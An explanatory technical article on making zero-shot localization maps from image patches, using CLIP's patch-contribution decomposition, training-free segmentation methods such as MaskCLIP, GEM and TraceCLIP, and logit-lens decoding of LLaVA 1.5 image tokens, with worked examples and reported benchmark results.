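# Zero-shot localization and segmentation by decoding image patches into words

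## The models, and what it means to decode a patch into words

Zero-shot localization by decoding image patches uses a model to find where an object lies in a picture. "Zero-shot" means that the model had no training on outlines or boxes for the task. The model divides the picture into small squares, called image patches, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A researcher picks a word such as "cat", computes a score for that word at every patch, and arranges the scores in the same grid as the patches to form a localization map.

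Two kinds of model supply such maps. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable vectors. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits CLIP's image vector into one contribution from each patch and compares each one with a text, which gives a patch-contribution map. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes an image and text as input and writes text. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024) computes the probability of a word from a VLM's internal vector at each patch, which gives a word-probability map.

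### From pixels to image tokens

Both kinds of map start from a vision transformer, the image model that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Transformers were first used on text, where the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied the same architecture to images with as few changes as possible. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. The network lists each patch's pixel values in a row and multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, 1,024 numbers in the "Large" version. It then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence, and the sum is the image token for that patch. At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout of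 the patches, so the network has to learn it from data.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the Large version. Each layer has an attention step followed by a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each step adds its output to the token:

- token after attention = token + attention output
- token after the layer = token after attention + MLP output

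A token's final vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers added. This running sum, called the residual stream, makes it possible to trace CLIP's image vector back to individual patches. It also tends to keep vectors from different layers in comparable coordinates, which matters for decoding them into words.

Attention moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token by three learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how strongly the first should draw on the second. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, 16 in the Large version, and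 each is an attention head with its own matrices. Heads can specialize. Gandelsman and colleagues found some in CLIP whose outputs align with descriptions of colours, and others whose outputs align with descriptions of shapes or numbers of objects. The MLP works on each token separately.

Attention mixes the tokens at every layer, so an image token is tied to its patch only by position. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that this mixing makes the content of a single image token more complex in the deeper layers of the encoder. The architecture does not force the token in row 5, column 9 to keep representing what is in that patch. Every localization map depends on tokens still representing their own patches, and whether they do has to be tested empirically.

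The sequence also contains a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, and it gathers information from the patches through attention. Its final state represents the whole image.

### What CLIP's training compares

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP measures how well two vectors u and v match by their cosine similarity, (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers the similarity between that image and the other texts.

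The trained model can classify images without further training. It encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for every class and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. On ImageNet, a standard classification test, this method reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

CLIP's training does not involve location. In the versions with a vision transformer, the image vector is a linear projection of the class token alone. Training compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole text, never a patch with a word. If the patches showing a dog contribute most to the match with "dog", that is a by-product of learning to match whole images with whole captions.

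### An image's path through LLaVA 1.5

Much of the work on word-probability maps uses LLaVA 1.5, an open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). A small network called an adapter connects its CLIP image encoder to Vicuna, an existing language model.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) describes the first steps. Preprocessing crops the image to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP's encoder then divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Anyone who lays a map of the patches over the original photograph has to undo the crop and resizing, or the map will be misaligned.

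CLIP's encoder turns the patches into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The adapter, a two-layer MLP, then converts each vector to the language model's input length, which is 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter version, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The prompt text follows these image tokens, and the combined sequence runs through the language model, which has 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version.

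LLaVA passes on the patch vectors and leaves out the vector for the whole image. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the original LLaVA with patch vectors from before and after CLIP's last layer. On a set of school science questions, vectors from before the last layer gave slightly higher accuracy (90.92%) than vectors from after it (89.96%). The researchers guessed that the last layer favours global properties of the image, while the layer before it keeps more local detail.

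The adapter processes each patch separately, so the image tokens stay in the same order as the patches in the grid. Counting from zero, image token 200 is the patch in row 8, column 8, because 200 = 8 × 24 + 8. Other VLMs don't keep this correspondence between tokens and patches. InstructBLIP, the second model that Jiang and colleagues studied, condenses the patches into a smaller set of vectors, so they used only LLaVA for localization.

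In CLIP's image encoder, every token can attend to every other, but in the language model a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens therefore cannot attend to the question. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) concludes that the words decoded from image tokens depend only on the image. A map for "cat" will be the same whether the user asks about the cat or the weather. This holds only when the image comes first, so the prompt order is worth checking.

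The first stage of training teaches the model to caption 558,000 images by changing only the adapter. The second changes both the adapter and the language model, using 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Both stages reduce a loss of the same form, the sum of −log p(answer token | image, preceding text) over the tokens of the answer. The model takes image tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them.

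### The unembedding matrix and the logit lens

To write a word, a language model multiplies its final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix. This matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so the result is one score, or logit, per token. A token's logit is high when the model's vector has a large component in the direction of that token's vector. Softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities. The probability of token j is exp(zⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(zₖ) over all tokens k in the vocabulary.

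The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for text-only models, applies the same matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which words score highest. This may work because all the layers add to the same running sum, so a direction that represents "cat" at the end may represent something similar halfway through.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two text models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also reports that even where the lens appears to work, its output is hard to interpret, because models represent the same feature differently at different layers. An unreadable result may therefore mean either that the information is absent or that it lies in directions the unembedding matrix does not pick up.

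The procedure is the same for an image token. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, the tokens inside a plate decode to nothing informative in the early layers, then to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For a hat and a bowl, the right noun already ranks at the top in the earliest layers.

### Why readable image tokens are a surprise

A text-only model is trained to predict the next word at every position, so its vectors naturally move towards the directions of words. An image position has no next word to predict and gets a training signal only indirectly, when a later text position attends to it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) argues that this signal is weak for most image tokens. The last layer gets no signal at image positions, because no later layer reads its output there.

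There is no obvious reason to expect words at the input either. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, showed that a single linear layer between an image encoder and an unchanged language model is enough to caption images. The vectors this layer produces do not correspond to any vocabulary token. Neo and colleagues likewise describe the output of LLaVA's adapter as meaningless when decoded through the vocabulary.

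Yet words do appear in later layers. Neo and colleagues took 170 photographs from COCO, a collection with hand-drawn object outlines. Each photograph had an object covering roughly a sixth of the picture. At the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the patches on the object had the object's name as their top word. The best layer was, on average, number 25.7 out of 33. For the smaller VLM Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was only 6.5%. Some of the decoded words were more specific than the object's name. For example, patches on a patterned sweater gave "diam", apparently the start of "diamond".

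The test behind the 23.7% share is stricter than a map requires, because the exact name has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. A map for "cat" works if the word is more probable at the cat's patches than elsewhere, even where some other word ranks first.

How readable the tokens appear also depends on the decoding method. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained nine combinations of image encoder and language model and asked GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five words for a patch fitted the image. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of image tokens were judged readable in the lower layers of every combination, but the share rose to 60–80% in late layers for those built on the language model OLMo. Comparing the tokens with the model's input embeddings gave 34–62% for the OLMo combinations from the input onward, which is hard to reconcile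 with the idea that an adapter's output never has readable meaning. Their method, which compares image tokens with the vectors of words inside real sentences, made most tokens readable at nearly every layer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it averaged 55–62%.

These percentages somewhat overstate how well the tokens indicate location, because the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Such tokens are readable but don't help map where things are.

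Krojer and colleagues offer a partial explanation of the surprise. Image tokens entering the language model most resemble text vectors from its middle layers, around 8 to 16, and resemble word embeddings less. If that is right, the adapter delivers something like half-processed text, which the language model can use even though the logit lens does not decode it into a meaningful word.

Even in late layers, the top word does not always describe the patch. For a patch showing the word "couch" in an image of written text, Krojer and colleagues got "potato" from the logit lens, a word that could plausibly follow "couch". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) shows patches that decode to commas, "a" and "in" at layers 26 to 28. When a component common to text in general is removed, the same patches decode to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". Neo and colleagues found that patches of empty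 background decoded to numbers, possibly counts of the objects in view.

### What a map gives, and what to ask of it

In computer vision, classification identifies what is in an image, localization gives its position as a point or a box, and segmentation produces a mask by assigning every pixel to the object or its surroundings. A localization map is coarser than a mask. In LLaVA 1.5 it has 576 cells, and an object 28 pixels wide after resizing spans two or three cells across. The cell with the highest score gives a point, and a threshold on the scores gives a blocky mask.

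Some VLMs can also localize by writing the coordinates of a box as text. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out that a model can write correct coordinates for a grey cat without any link between "cat" and the image tokens that cover it. So a correct box is no evidence that the map will be good. They also found that maps from the newer Qwen2.5-VL often work poorly, although the model is capable.

Once there is a rule for turning a map's scores into regions, comparing those regions with human-drawn masks shows whether the map matches the object. It doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the patches the map highlights. This dependence is called grounding, and testing for it means changing the image tokens and checking whether the answer changes.

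A good match does not show that the model uses the decoded words, because the researcher does the decoding. When LLaVA answers a question, it never applies the unembedding matrix to an image token in a middle layer, so the probabilities in the map play no part in the computation, though the vectors they are computed from may or may not. Krojer and colleagues state that they did not study whether their readings of image tokens affect what a VLM goes on to do. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a mask, but it is the main thing left to test for someone who presents the map as the reason for an answer.

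## Making a map from CLIP

CLIP scores an image against a text by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their vectors scaled by the vectors' lengths. If the image vector is a sum of one vector per patch, the score is therefore a sum of one number per patch. Gandelsman and colleagues showed that the image vector of CLIP's vision transformers is very nearly such a sum, so making a patch-contribution map requires no training and no change to what the model computes.

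### Splitting the image vector by patch

The image vector is the final class token multiplied by a projection matrix P, and the final class token is its starting vector plus everything the layers added. Multiplication by P is linear, so it applies to each term separately:

image vector = P(starting class token) + Σ over layers of P(attention output) + Σ over layers of P(MLP output)

Each attention output splits further, into a sum over heads and positions. The contribution of position i through head h of layer l is

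c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W(l, h) · z(i, l−1)

where z(i, l−1) is the token at position i as it enters the layer, α is the attention weight from the class token to that position, and W combines the head's value matrix with its output matrix. Every c has the same number of dimensions as a text vector, so a researcher can compare any of them with a text.

The last step is to sum c(i, l, h) over all layers and heads, which gives one vector c(i) for each patch. The patch's score for a text vector t is the dot product c(i) · t. Summing over positions instead gives one vector per head, which Gandelsman and colleagues used to find the heads for colour and shape. CLIP also divides by the vectors' lengths, but this scales every patch's score equally, so leaving it out does not change the pattern of the map.

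One complication is layer normalization, a rescaling step that many versions of CLIP apply to the class token just before the projection. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. The step is not linear, because μ and σ depend on the whole vector. But once an image has run through the model, μ and σ are just two numbers, and the step becomes

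LN(x) = (γ/σ) · x − (μγ/σ − β)

Gandelsman and colleagues fold the multiplier γ/σ into P and split the constant equally among all the contributions. The multiplier can change which patches match a text because it stretches some dimensions more than others. The equal split is a convention that shifts every patch's score for a given text by the same amount, so it moves the map's zero point without changing the ranking of the patches.

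### Which parts of the sum matter

The map leaves out the starting class token, the MLP outputs, and the part of each attention output that comes from the class token attending to itself, because none of these belong to a patch. To find out how much these terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation. They replaced a term with its average over ImageNet's validation images, so that it carried no information about the image being classified, and measured how well the model still classified images.

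The test covered three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in the Base model with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16), and from 75.3% to 74.1% in the Large model with 14-pixel patches (ViT-L/14). Replacing both the MLP terms and the class token's contribution to itself lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points across the three models. The patches therefore supply nearly everything CLIP needs to classify an image.

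The same test shows which attention layers matter. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the attention terms cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell drastically. A map made from only those four layers should therefore lose little.

The early layers may still matter, because the ablation removes only a layer's direct contribution to the image vector. Later layers still receive that layer's output and build on it. Gandelsman and colleagues note that their method does not capture these indirect effects. A high score at a patch therefore shows only that the class token drew matching content from that position. Attention in earlier layers may have brought some of that content from elsewhere in the image.

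### A worked example, and subtracting the average map

Suppose an image has four patches and the vectors have two dimensions. The text vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "cat". Patch 1 contributes (0.30, 0.10), so its "dog" score is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30.

| Patch | Contribution | "Dog" score | "Cat" score | Mean | "Dog" minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.020 |
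| 2 | (0.25, −0.05) | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.140 | 0.030 |
| 3 | (0.02, 0.20) | 0.136 | 0.172 | 0.154 | −0.018 |
| 4 | (−0.05, 0.15) | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.070 | −0.020 |
| Sum | (0.52, 0.40) | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 0.012 |

The four "dog" scores add up to 0.656, which is also the dot product of the whole image vector with "dog". But they make a poor map, because all four are positive and patch 3 scores nearly as high as patch 2 even though it matches "cat" better than "dog". Subtracting the two-class mean fixes this by making patches 1 and 2 positive and patches 3 and 4 negative.

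The subtraction works because the two text vectors are similar, so a patch that contributes strongly in their shared direction scores high for both words. Since the dot product is linear, subtracting the mean map is the same as scoring the patches with the "dog" vector minus the mean text vector. That difference, here (0.1, −0.1), keeps only what sets "dog" apart. Gandelsman and colleagues subtract the average map over the descriptions of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

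*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides independent evidence that CLIP maps need a correction of this kind. Its maps, made by comparing patch tokens with texts, had bright spots in irrelevant places. The map for an empty string closely resembled those for real class names, including the bright spots, so much of each map had nothing to do with the class. The paper's correction also subtracts an average over classes, with more weight on the classes that match the whole image well.

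A corrected map depends on which classes are averaged. A score of zero means that the patch matches the word about as well as it matches the average class, not that the object is absent. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", the "cat" map is the exact negative of the "dog" map. If the classes were all dog breeds, subtracting the average would remove most of what dogs have in common. Published maps should therefore include the list of classes.

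The correction matters when a researcher sets a threshold on the map for one word. It makes no difference when each patch is assigned to its best-scoring class, because it subtracts the same amount from every class score at that patch. In the example, the raw scores already assign patches 1 and 2 to "dog" and the others to "cat".

### Why the final patch tokens match text poorly

A simpler method skips the decomposition and uses the token that CLIP's last layer outputs for each patch. The projection P can turn each token into a vector with as many dimensions as a text vector. *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (2024) describes the standard procedure, which computes the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and the text vector for each class, then assigns the patch to the most similar class.

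In standard CLIP, this gives bad maps that are often inverted. Li and colleagues found that the background tends to match an object's name better than the object does. In *Grounding Everything*, Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2024) measured a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of only 10.4% on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

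In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for where location information is lost. They ran ViT-B/16 on COCO photographs, took vectors from several places in its last layer, and compared them with class names. Region accuracy is the share of objects for which the right name is the best match for the average vector inside the object's true box. Pointing accuracy is the share for which the patch that best matches the right name lies inside the box.

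| Vector compared with the text | Region accuracy | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token entering the last layer | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Value vector in the last layer | 8.4% | 21.8% |
| Attention output | 35.7% | 48.9% |
| Token plus attention output | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| Final token, after the MLP | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| Patch contribution, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% |

The patch contributions do best by a wide margin. The gap is even wider with ViT-L/14, where pointing accuracy is 68.9% for the contributions and 14.0% for the final tokens.

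This is partly because of how CLIP is trained. The image vector is computed only from the class token's output, so the last layer's outputs at the patch positions are unused. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) point out in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* that training therefore shapes only the class token's query in this layer. It also shapes the patches' keys and values, but their queries don't affect the image vector.

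Untrained queries can't be the whole explanation, because the attention output at the patch positions still does fairly well in the table. The big drop comes one step later, when the layer adds that output to the old token, which matches text very poorly. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, removed this addition from the last layer of ViT-B/16, which raised mIoU on Pascal VOC from 13.4% to 30.4%. Removing the MLP instead raised it only to 13.8%.

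Li and colleagues had attributed more of the problem to the MLPs. They found that the last MLP's output at the class token was further from the correct class names than the names of wrong classes were. The evidence from ViT-B/16 suggests that the addition is the main cause, since Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the MLP's output with its average over all patches, and the final tokens got no better. The evidence from ViT-L/14 is less clear. Zohra and colleagues found that removing the addition raised mIoU from 6.5% to only 8.3%, but removing both the addition and the MLP raised it to 34.0%.

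### Keeping the values: MaskCLIP

Several methods repair the patch tokens by changing the last layer or layers while leaving all the trained weights alone. The earliest of these is MaskCLIP, from Zhou and colleagues. (Two unrelated systems have the same name, so it's worth checking which one a table of results refers to.)

Like the patch-contribution map, MaskCLIP starts from the observation that the attention output for the whole image is a weighted average of the patches' values, followed by a linear layer F. Because F is linear, the output equals Σ αᵢ F(vᵢ), where αᵢ is the attention weight on patch i and vᵢ its value. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if this average matches text well, the individual F(vᵢ) probably do too. MaskCLIP therefore discards the queries, keys and attention weights, and compares each F(vᵢ) with the class names.

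A last-layer patch contribution is the same quantity with the attention weights left in. In the COCO tests, pointing accuracy was 65.7% with the weights and 21.8% without them. But when Liu and colleagues used both kinds of vector to segment images, assigning each patch to its best class, the contributions averaged 25.6% mIoU over five benchmarks and the plain values averaged 26.3%.

A likely reason is that the two tasks involve different comparisons. Pointing compares patches for one word, and the attention weights help by lowering the scores of patches that get little attention from the class token. Segmentation compares words at one patch. Within a single head, the weight multiplies the scores for all words equally, so it cannot change which word scores highest. The weights still affect how much each head contributes, but that seems to matter less. So a map that locates a dog well may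 be no better than other maps at labelling every patch.

Zhou and colleagues added two refinements that need no training. One averages the predictions of patches with similar keys. The other drops any class whose confidence stays below 0.5 at every patch, because most classes on a long list are absent from a given image and only cause errors. The maps are still noisy, as *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) notes. That method smooths them by averaging the vectors of patches that have similar features in DINO, a separate image model, and requires training one small layer. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) use the smoothed vectors to map concepts learned by another network, so the user doesn't have to choose the words in advance.

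### Letting similar patches attend to each other: GEM

MaskCLIP treats each patch on its own. A second approach keeps attention between patches but changes how the model computes the weights. In the last layer, the ordinary query-key weights spread over the whole image. CLIP Surgery, by Li and colleagues, replaces the queries and keys with values, so the weights become softmax(s · VVᵀ), where s is a scaling factor. Each patch then attends most to itself and to patches with similar content, which usually belong to the same object. CLIP Surgery sums these new attention outputs over several layers in a separate path that skips the MLPs and runs alongside the unchanged original path.

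Bousselham and colleagues found that comparing queries with queries, or keys with keys, works about as well as comparing values with values. They call all three self-self attention, and their method, GEM, combines them. For each one, GEM multiplies the tokens by the layer's query, key or value matrix and scales the results to length 1, so that long vectors don't dominate. It then replaces every vector with a weighted average of the vectors similar to it, computes new attention weights from these averages, and applies them to the values. Finally, it averages the three outputs.

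Repeated averaging pulls similar vectors towards a common mean, so self-self attention works as a soft form of clustering. More rounds give fewer, larger clusters. In tests by Bousselham and colleagues, a second round slightly improved results on Pascal VOC, which averages 1.5 classes per image, but slightly worsened them on Pascal Context, which labels the whole scene and averages 4.8.

With ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC, the GEM paper reports 28.6% mIoU for MaskCLIP, 41.2% for CLIP Surgery and 46.2% for GEM. The GEM figure matches the two-round run in the paper's comparison, while the recommended default of one round scored 45.5%. GEM scored lower with the larger ViT-L/14, at 44.6%. It also has trouble with some phrases. For "Human body", it highlighted the body of a car as well as the person.

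Whether queries, keys and values work equally well depends on the rest of the method. Zohra and colleagues changed only the attention weights in the last layer and kept the addition and the MLP. Values then gave 45.3% on Pascal VOC, queries 33.2% and keys 21.3%. They also replaced softmax, which gives every patch some weight, with entmax, which sets low weights to zero. This raised the score for queries to 42.6% but lowered the score for values to 42.5%. Attention based on values was already concentrated on the right patches, so there was little noise to remove.

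Methods of this kind produce vectors that CLIP never computes when it matches an image with a text. This doesn't matter if the goal is to produce a mask. But Li and colleagues present their maps as explanations of CLIP, and a patch-contribution map is better suited to that purpose because its scores add up to approximately the score that CLIP gives.

### Combining the two: TraceCLIP

TraceCLIP, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, uses patch contributions to guide self-self attention. It first compares each patch's last-layer contribution with the class names to give the patch a provisional label and a confidence between 0 and 1. These labels roughly show the boundaries between objects.

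The method then computes a distance D between any two patches, which is the length of the shortest path between them across the grid. A step between neighbours with the same label has length 1. A step between neighbours with different labels has length 1 plus the lower of their two confidences. For example, if one patch is labelled "dog" with confidence 0.9 and its neighbour is labelled "grass" with confidence 0.6, the step has length 1.6. TraceCLIP converts D into a factor proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ sets how far influence can spread.

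Finally, TraceCLIP computes attention weights by comparing queries with queries, multiplies them by this factor raised to the power 1.5, and rescales them to sum to 1. It averages the patches' values using these weights and compares each average with the class names. Each patch therefore draws mainly on patches that look similar and lie on the same side of any confident boundary.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight segmentation benchmarks, five without a background class and three with one. The table gives average mIoU.

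| Model and setting | TraceCLIP | Best earlier method in the comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, no background class | 39.8% | 38.2% | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16, with background class | 42.7% | 41.4% | 1.3 |
| ViT-L/14, no background class | 39.0% | 34.5% | 4.5 |
| ViT-L/14, with background class | 38.4% | 35.5% | 2.9 |

TraceCLIP's gains are real, but they don't hold on every benchmark, and the comparison with other methods is incomplete. On Pascal VOC with a background class, two earlier methods score slightly higher with ViT-B/16 (59.1% and 58.9%, against TraceCLIP's 58.8%). The gains are largest with ViT-L/14, but the comparison has no figures there for NACLIP, the method from *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* and the strongest rival with ViT-B/16. It also leaves out SC-CLIP, which Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*,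 list at 40.1% on Pascal Context with ViT-B/16. TraceCLIP scores 36.6% on that dataset, though the test settings may differ.

The contributions also improve the results less than the name suggests. Most of the gain over raw patch tokens comes from query-query attention, which lets similar patches share information. On the five benchmarks without a background class, raw patch tokens average 11.9%, query-query attention alone averages 37.5%, and adding the contribution-based factor brings this to 39.8%.

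### Image encoders other than CLIP's vision transformer

Many image models, such as DeiT and DINO, have no text encoder. DeiT learned to classify ImageNet images, and DINO learned from images without labels. Their output is also a sum of contributions, but they have no text vector to compare these with. Swin adds another difficulty because it restricts attention to small windows and merges patches across its layers.

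Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, handle both problems. Their first algorithm works backwards from the model's output through the recorded computation. It splits every linear step into its parts and stops at the first non-linear one, so nobody has to derive the sum by hand for each architecture. Their second algorithm learns a linear map fᵢ for each component cᵢ (an attention head or an MLP) so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. The training minimizes

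1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), CLIP's image vector) + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term pushes each map towards a pure rotation or reflection, which keeps the relative sizes of the features in a component. Without it, a map could make a component that mainly registers shape appear to be about texture. The training needs images but no labels.

The translation into CLIP's space is imperfect. Balasubramanian and colleagues described each DeiT component by its ten best-matching ImageNet classes, once with DeiT's own classifier and once through CLIP. The two descriptions were identical for only 18.5% of components, and for 8% when a single shared map was used. The resulting heatmaps still segment reasonably well, with an mIoU of 52.9% for DeiT, 48.6% for DINO and 43.4% for Swin. A poor heatmap for one of these models may therefore come from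 the translation rather than the model.

The rule about the last four layers doesn't carry over either. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated layers from the last one backwards, CLIP's accuracy soon dropped to zero, but DeiT, DINO and Swin, all trained on ImageNet, reached zero only after losing more than half their layers. They therefore decomposed the last ten layers of DeiT and DINO, and the last twelve of Swin.

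Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet, a convolutional network, instead of a vision transformer. A ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but it then sets all negative numbers to zero, so the result is no longer a simple sum over layers. Bu and Gandelsman decompose only the final step, where an attention layer pools the grid of image positions into one vector. That vector is an exact sum over heads and positions, and it splits further by neuron, meaning one channel of the last convolutional layer. Each neuron-head pair contributes almost entirely along a single direction in CLIP's space. Replacing every pair's contribution with its component along that direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%.

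To map a class, Bu and Gandelsman pick the 20,000 neuron-head pairs whose directions best match the class name. For each pair, they multiply the neuron's activation at every position by the head's contribution score there, then add up the results. Each factor corrects errors in the other. In an example for "dog", the neurons also responded to a cat and the head maps gave the dog negative scores, but the product had neither error. Because the product is no longer a share of CLIP's score, the map is more a segmentation tool than a decomposition of that score.

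On Pascal Context, the method reached 26.2% mIoU, compared with 22.8% for MaskCLIP and 22.2% for self-self attention on the same ResNet. The head maps alone reached 24.7%, so the neurons add only 1.5 points. Vision transformers give better masks than ResNet-based CLIP, which also works on a coarser grid, with one cell per 32 pixels across instead of 16.

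## Making a map from a vision-language model

A VLM such as LLaVA 1.5 can score a patch against a word without a separate text encoder, because its language model's unembedding matrix contains a vector for every vocabulary token. Jiang and colleagues apply this matrix to the image tokens to map a word's probability across the image. This takes one run of the model and no training.

### The procedure

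1. Run the image through the model and keep the vector h(l, i) of every image token i after every layer l of the language model.
2. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix. This gives one logit z(l, i, v) for each token v in the vocabulary.
3. Apply softmax to get the probability of the chosen word w: p(l, i, w) = exp(z(l, i, w)) / Σᵥ exp(z(l, i, v)).
4. For each image token, keep the highest probability that the word reaches at any layer: m(i, w) = max over l of p(l, i, w).
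5. Arrange the 576 values of m in a 24 by 24 grid, row by row.

Jiang and colleagues call these values the model's internal confidence in the object. Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the chosen word, so one run can produce maps for any number of words. But 576 tokens, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 give about 590 million logits, so it is easier to choose the words first and store only their probabilities.

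The formula leaves out a step. In normal use, a language model rescales its final vector with a normalization layer before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. *VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026), which uses such maps to find small objects in large photographs, applies the same rescaling to vectors from earlier layers. The rescaling matters because softmax is sensitive to scale. Logits of (4, 1, 2, 0) give the first word a probability of 0.831, but tripling them raises it to 0.997. Krojer and colleagues found that the vectors of image tokens are often ten to a hundred times as long as those of text tokens. Without rescaling, softmax could give nearly all the probability at each patch to a single word, making the map nearly black and white.

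### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "dog", "grass", "the" and "sky", and the model has three layers. One patch shows a dog and another shows grass.

| Patch | Layer | Logits (dog, grass, the, sky) | Top word | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | (1, 1, 2, 0) | the | 0.197 |
| Dog | 2 | (4, 1, 2, 0) | dog | 0.831 |
| Dog | 3 | (2, 1, 3, 0) | the | 0.237 |
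| Grass | 1 | (0, 1, 2, 0) | the | 0.083 |
| Grass | 2 | (1, 4, 2, 0) | grass | 0.041 |
| Grass | 3 | (1, 2, 3, 0) | the | 0.087 |

For the dog patch at layer 2, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 2.7, 7.4 and 1.0. They add up to 65.7, and 54.6 / 65.7 = 0.831. This is the highest of the patch's three values, so it goes into the map. The grass patch gets 0.087.

Softmax partly replaces the subtraction of an average map used with CLIP. Adding the same amount to every logit at a patch leaves the probabilities unchanged, so matching all words strongly doesn't raise a patch's score. But softmax also lowers the probability of the object's name when words unrelated to the picture have high logits. At layer 3, "the" has a probability of 0.644 at the dog patch. Without "the" in the vocabulary, "dog" would have 0.665 there instead of 0.237. Real models have the same problem in their late layers.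 *When Language Overwrites Vision* shows that many patches there decode to punctuation and articles.

### One layer or the maximum over layers

In the example, layer 2 alone would make a better map than the maximum. "Dog" is 20 times as probable at the dog patch as at the grass patch in layer 2, but the map values differ by a factor of only 9.5, because the maximum for the grass patch is 0.087, from layer 3. Including more layers can raise a patch's value but never lower it, so a background patch that resembles the word at only one of 32 layers keeps that layer's score in the map.

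Taking the maximum over layers is useful because the best layer isn't known in advance. In *Encoded but Unused*, the hat's name appears in the earliest layers, but the plate's appears only in the middle ones. An object's colour and material can appear later than its name, as "red" and "glass" do there. A fixed early layer would miss the plate, and a fixed late layer might give punctuation instead of words. The maximum takes each word from the layer where it peaks, but neighbouring cells in the map may then come from different layers, so the map doesn't show the model's state at any one layer.

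Someone with a few mask-labelled images could compare individual layers on them, then use the best one to make maps for new images. This takes little effort, but it uses masks to choose the layer, so the result is no longer strictly zero-shot.

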